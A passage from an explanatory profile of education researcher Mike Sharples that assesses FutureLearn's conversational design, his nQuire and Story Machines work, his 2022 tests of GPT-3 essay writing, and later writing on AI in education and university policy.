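| Learners who posted a comment | 36% | 9% | 12% |
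| Learners who completed the course | 17% | 5% | 8% |

FutureLearn's learners were four times as likely to comment as Coursera's, and more than three times as likely to finish. The difference in commenting is probably real and due in part to the design, because people use a comment box in front of them more often than a forum they have to look for.

The completion figures leave out everyone who registered and never came. About 9% of all who registered for a FutureLearn course finished it. Ferguson, Scanlon and Harris (2016), in *Developing a Strategic Approach to MOOCs*, cite a median completion rate for MOOCs of 12.6% from 2015 research, so FutureLearn looks ordinary or worse if that research counted all registrants. The platforms also recorded progress differently. FutureLearn relied on learners clicking "mark as complete", while other platforms, according to the slides, used "viewed lecture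 material".

Even if the gap in completion is real, conversation may not be the cause, because the platforms offered different courses to different people. A link between commenting and finishing within FutureLearn would not prove that commenting helps people finish either, since keen learners probably do more of both. The company could have tested this by running one course with comments for a randomly chosen half of the learners and none for the rest.

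The figures don't support the argument about scale. FutureLearn had the smallest courses of the three and the highest rate of commenting. About 2,400 people commented in its average course, compared with about 4,200 in Coursera's, so a learner who wanted many people to talk to would have found more of them on Coursera. A fairer test would compare small and large runs of the same FutureLearn course.

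The word "conversation" raises a further difficulty. Sharples' slides state that all human learning involves conversation, including conversation with oneself. If so, somebody who watches a Coursera lecture in silence and thinks about it is also conversing, and the theory is no reason to add a comment box. The case for the box depends on the narrower claim that written discussion with strangers helps people learn. The number of people who post at least once is weak evidence for this, because "Hello from Brazil" counts as a comment, but nobody has to reconsider anything to write it. Sharples was aware of the difference between commenting and conversing, and in 2017 he and three co-authors wrote a conference paper on identifying the real conversations among FutureLearn's comments.

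### Whose platform was it?

Accounts of Sharples's role vary. In his first-person Open University profile, he writes that as academic lead he "informed" FutureLearn's approach to social learning. OEB's *How to Design Digital Learning at Scale*, a notice for a talk, says he led the design of the platform. The more modest account is easier to believe, because FutureLearn was a company with its own designers and developers, who had to turn a theory into pages that worked for millions of people. Sharples supplied the theory, much of which was Pask's and Laurillard's, and argued for building the platform around it.

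The academics who taught the courses had less say. A contributor to the British Educational Research Association objected that the provider of a MOOC, rather than the educator, decides its design. The provider's control is hard to reconcile with a theory that began with people improvising their own settings for learning.

The Open University no longer owns FutureLearn. It sold half the company to SEEK, an Australian employment business, in 2019, and Global University Systems, a private education group, bought the platform in 2022. All the figures above come from FutureLearn's early years under the university.

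### nQuire, the reports and the book

Sharples continued his work on learning outside the classroom by leading the development of nQuire, which grew from the Personal Inquiry software into a public website that the Open University runs with the BBC. It supports what he calls citizen inquiry, in which members of the public investigate questions about their own lives and surroundings. People can create or join "missions", which may be confidential surveys or open investigations, such as one on clouds and weather.

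By 2019, more than 70,000 people had completed a survey of British gardens for the BBC and the British Trust for Ornithology. Another 41,000 had completed one on creativity and wellbeing, a completion rate of 70%. That is far above any MOOC's, but a survey takes much less time than a course. Filling in somebody else's questionnaire is also a small part of scientific inquiry. The missions that people write themselves are closer to the aim, so their number would be a better measure of success.

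From 2012 the Open University also published *Innovating Pedagogy*, a series of reports that Sharples established to inform teachers and policy makers about new methods of teaching, learning and assessment. His book *Practical Pedagogy* (2019) describes forty such methods. Conversation is less prominent in this work than in the 2007 theory. It is one of sixteen entries in the list of teaching methods he was using in 2019, along with "construction", which covers building things in Minecraft, and "cross-context", which covers carrying a tablet between school and home.

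## What has he written about AI as an emeritus professor?

Sharples was an emeritus professor by 2020, when the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Mike Sharples* (2020) introduced him as one. Since then he has mostly written and given talks, and has returned to his original subject, computers and writing. He is also an honorary visiting professor at Anglia Ruskin University's Centre for Innovation in Higher Education, which still listed him in June 2026.

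It is less clear which editorial posts he still holds. Anglia Ruskin University's *Professor Mike Sharples* and his Open University profile both name him as associate editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies*, where he co-wrote an editors' piece in 2016. But the newest paper on Anglia Ruskin's page dates from 2017, so he may have given up the post since. DergiPark, a Turkish journal platform, listed him in 2024 as an editor of the *Journal of Educational Technology and Online Learning*. In December 2024 Sharples announced on the social network Bluesky that he had become associated with an Oxford University group on AI in education.

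### *Story Machines*

Sharples told Furze that he and Pérez y Pérez agreed to write a book together around twenty years before they did so, as a lockdown project during the pandemic. They couldn't decide which book to write, so they wrote two. *Story Machines* (2022) is for general readers, particularly people who write or teach writing. Its companion, *An Introduction to Narrative Generators*, shows computing students how story-generating programs work. Oxford University Press published it in 2023, according to Online Learning Legends.

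The history in *Story Machines* starts long before computers. In 1845 John Clark exhibited a clockwork machine that composed Latin verse, and Sharples says it could produce over 28 million different verses. It combined words in a fixed pattern, much as the Logo poetry programs did, so the number of verses is little guide to their quality. The book then covers the Surrealists, the story programs of the 1970s, MEXICA and GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Story Machines by Mike Sharples and Rafael Pérez y Pérez*, Furze found the book playful and easy to follow, with one chapter on how to build a story generator without any knowledge of computing.

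According to Furze's review, the book's main criticisms of machine writers are that they can't correct themselves, wander off the subject, and lack the self-awareness needed to revise. In the terms of Sharples' earlier account, they have engagement without reflection. That was a fair description of GPT-3. But MEXICA does reflect, checking its story every few actions, and still writes much worse prose than GPT-3, so a good writer must need more than reflection. As his own example, Furze had a commercial AI writer introduce his review. It invented a subtitle for the book and described the contents as a virtual-reality experience.

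*The new storytellers* (Dick, 2022), a one-page review of *Story Machines* in *Science*, carried the summary "Computer-crafted tales offer insight into human creativity." A reviewer for ICT in Education doubted this, calling the book detailed and enjoyable but "not entirely convincing", because AI seemed to reveal more about how computers imitate creativity than about creativity itself. The objection is strong against GPT-3, which nobody designed to work like a human writer, but weaker against MEXICA, which Pérez y Pérez built from an account of human writing. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez make the same distinction when they say that nobody should expect story models and language models to do what the other does. They also call *Story Machines* the first historical overview of creative writing by computer, though Pérez y Pérez co-wrote it.

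As early as 1993, Sharples told a journalist that a computer would write a novel within twenty years, according to Sawyer (2024), who interviewed him for a podcast. Sawyer adds that this has happened but that you probably won't enjoy the result. He doesn't name the novel or say whether it was written by 2013. In a weak sense, the forecast came true that same year, when Scott French published *Just This Once*, a novel in the style of Jacqueline Susann that he wrote with the help of a program he had spent eight years developing. French's book doesn't count if Sharples meant a computer working alone.

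### Essays by machine

While thinking of ways to promote *Story Machines*, Sharples realised that students could use the same kind of program to write their essays. He posted a Twitter thread, which drew 43,000 engagements, and wrote blog posts for the London School of Economics, including *AI now writes essays how might teachers respond* (2022). The fullest version, *Automated Essay Writing* (2022), appeared in a journal that August, nearly four months before ChatGPT was released.

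Sharples tested GPT-3, which he compares to the text completer on a phone, except that it takes account of hundreds of words instead of the last few characters. He gave it the opening "The construct of 'learning styles' is problematic because" and used its first attempt, a short, well-organised student essay that cited a 1997 article by Dunn and Dunn. Dunn and Dunn are real researchers, but Sharples could find neither the article nor any study of theirs with the findings the essay described.

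Two plagiarism checkers rated the essay over 95% original. Sharples then asked GPT-3 whether a human or a computer had written it, and the answer leaned towards a computer. He asked the same question about the introduction to one of his own most cited papers. The answer again listed signs of a machine, including a "somewhat stilted, awkward style of writing". He concluded that a new generator would soon be able to fool any good detector, and that the contest between them was futile.

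He also cites a small study in which professors graded essays without knowing that GPT-3 had written some of them. GPT-3 got a C for research methods, where the human essays got a B and a D, and a B- for law, but it failed creative writing. A student could pay about 50 US cents for the kind of essay that essay mills sold for up to £400. To show that researchers could cheat too, Sharples gave GPT-3 the title of a real article from the same journal, and it produced a 2,200-word paper in under five minutes. He predicted a flood of such papers.

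Sharples explained the fake reference by saying that language models have "no internal inspectable model of how the world works" against which to check their text. He repeated the point in *Generative AI and academic writing*, a set of slides from after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. (He made it to Furze as well, but software transcribed that interview and has him calling many generated texts "simply accurate", when the next sentence shows that he meant the opposite.)

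This treats two claims as one. One is that the model has nothing to check its text against, which has held up poorly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which builds on a language model, solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, so text that merely looked like a proof would have failed. Lean follows rules that people wrote and can inspect, so pairing it with a language model comes close to the mixture of neural and symbolic AI that Sharples thought might solve the problem.

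His other claim, that nobody can inspect the model's knowledge, has held up better. Researchers can identify some of what a language model represents internally, but nobody can read all of it as they can read the rules in MEXICA. Models also still get plain facts wrong, so Sharples' advice to read their output critically is still good, even if part of his reason for it no longer holds.

### What he wanted teachers to do

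Students have often adopted technologies, such as calculators and mobile phones, before their schools were ready for them. Sharples says that institutions respond in a predictable sequence of "ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate". He wanted them to accommodate AI sooner. A teacher could generate several essays on a topic with AI and have students criticise them and write better ones. Students could also generate their own AI answers, judge them by the marking criteria and draw on them for an essay. In creative writing, a student and the AI could write alternate paragraphs, so the student has to respond to unexpected turns in the story.

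These are sensible exercises, but those that rely on finding faults get harder to run as faults get rarer. A 15-year-old can learn a lot from discovering that a reference is fake, but may find nothing wrong if nine references out of ten are sound and the tenth is real and only slightly misdescribed.

Sharples also suggested assignments that AI could not do, such as a report on the student's own research project, followed by a reflection on the teacher's feedback. GPT-3 could produce about 3,000 words at most and had no information about the project. In his slides, Sharples put GPT-4's limit at 25,000 words, and a student can now give a model the project notes and feedback and ask it to write the reflection.

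Sharples proposed that teachers mark some assignments for accuracy and argument, with AI allowed, and others for style and personal voice, with AI forbidden. But if detecting AI use is futile, as he says, teachers can enforce the ban only by watching students write, and he had set aside supervised exams as too formal and time-consuming.

### AI as a member of the group

In *Towards Social Generative AI for Education* (2023), Sharples proposed "social generative AI", his term for AI systems that would take part in group learning by conversing with people and with each other. Most advice about ChatGPT had assumed one student typing prompts. He expected AI to develop like the web, which took off once it became social. The proposal again draws on the theory of Pask, who had imagined people and computers in continual conversation as early as 1975.

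Sharples lists six roles that ChatGPT could already play in a group:

| Role | What the AI does | What the students might do |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility engine | Offers different ways to express an idea | Submit one prompt several times and compare the answers |
| Socratic opponent | Argues back | Take turns to challenge its position |
| Collaboration coach | Helps a group to research and solve a problem | Look up information for a joint assignment |
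| Co-designer | Contributes throughout a design project | Plan a website or a "classroom of the future" |
| Exploratorium | Provides ways to explore data | Try different charts of census data |
| Storyteller | Continues a story | Add characters and ask for versions without stereotypes |

In most of these roles, the AI supplies material for students to discuss among themselves. The collaboration coach sounds like the most social of the six, but Sharples gives it only one line in his table, and a search engine could do what the coach does in his example.

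He argues that to be a full participant, an AI would need to set goals, remember earlier conversations, build a lasting picture of each user, reflect on its output, learn from its mistakes and explain its reasoning. In 2023, ChatGPT began every chat afresh. Commercial chatbots have since gained some memory between chats, but Pask's theory requires an AI to change its position in response to a student's argument, which is much harder than remembering that she is studying the Tudors.

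Sharples also thinks such a system would have to care about learners. He defines care as a commitment to fulfil one's responsibilities respectfully, "not an emotion", so engineers could at least try to build it. He then faults current AI for being unable to empathise, so it's not clear that his idea of care excludes emotion.

As a starting point, he suggests a method from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles, some taken from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He adds that the whole system of people and machines has to work responsibly, not just the models, and that competing companies may put their products ahead of the people using them. He says learners should control their own data and nobody should manipulate them for commercial ends. This is in tension with his list of abilities, because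 an AI with a lasting picture of each student is a better partner in conversation but also holds the information a company would need to manipulate her.

Teachers would start the conversations and settle disputes. This partly fixes the weakness in the 2007 theory, in which two learners could agree on something false. Sharples leaves the question of how an AI would recognise a teacher's authority to future research.

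Nobody seems to have tested Sharples' proposal. A fair test would give every group the same task and time but only some groups an AI partner, then compare what each student had learned. A trial of an AI tutor that works with one student at a time would not test the proposal, because his claim is about what a group gains when an AI joins its conversation.

Sharples is wary of AI tutors that work without teachers. In October 2024 he wrote on Bluesky that universities or companies could offer online tutorials facilitated by AI. In April 2025 he recommended a critique of tutoring systems designed to replace human teachers. He said such systems would provide "a curriculum of compliance".

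### Advice on policy

His 2025 article "A systems approach to AI and education in a post-digital world" shifts his focus from classrooms to institutions. Summarising it on Bluesky that July, Sharples wrote that AI is "not a single tool but a series of disruptions", so education needs to remove obstacles in its systems, become more resilient and design sturdier policy.

His other posts show what he meant. In September 2024 he thought that OpenAI's new voice model might affect universities as much as ChatGPT had, since any provider could now offer spoken tutorials on any subject. A month later he wrote about semi-autonomous agents, and in January 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone could download. A university that had just finished its rules on essays would have had to reconsider them each time, and it is harder to say which rules would survive the next change. This view still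 improves on his 2022 account, in which a technology arrives once and schools eventually get used to it.

In *Governing generative AI in higher education*, Crompton, Burke and colleagues (2026) cite the article in support of a systemic approach and try to answer that question for universities. Sharples is the sixth of 37 authors. The study uses the Delphi method, in which experts give their views anonymously and then respond to a summary of them. The organisers invited 41 specialists, and 35 from 22 countries took part, most of them academics in educational technology. They answered open questions about what rules universities need, commented on the themes the researchers drew from their answers, then checked the findings and helped write the paper.

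Crompton and colleagues report that 88% of the panel wanted universities to combine binding policies with flexible guidelines. Four people preferred guidelines alone, and nobody wanted only formal policies. But 18 of the 35 also warned against relying heavily on formal policy at this stage, so the panel was split on how much of it there should be.

They identified eight areas for the rules to cover: academic integrity, ethical use, privacy, equal access, AI literacy, how to integrate AI into teaching, human oversight, and institutional support. Under academic integrity, for example, a policy would define misconduct and its penalties, while guidelines would explain what each course allows. To keep the rules current, they recommend six processes:

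- a standing committee on generative AI
- regular policy reviews
- staff training
- communication with everyone affected
- evaluation of AI's effects on learning
- monitoring of outside developments

Over half the panel asked for the committee, and half for a fixed cycle of reviews.

The list is a reasonable agenda for a university that has no policy, but the agreement behind it is weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers chose people who work in educational technology, few of whom were likely to want AI kept out of teaching. In the second round, they asked the panel whether the themes were complete, which is easier to agree on than which should come first when money is short. The study also did not test whether any of the rules work. Crompton and colleagues acknowledge that the panel did not directly represent students, employers or the companies that make the software. Students would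 have been especially useful because they could have said which rules they would follow.
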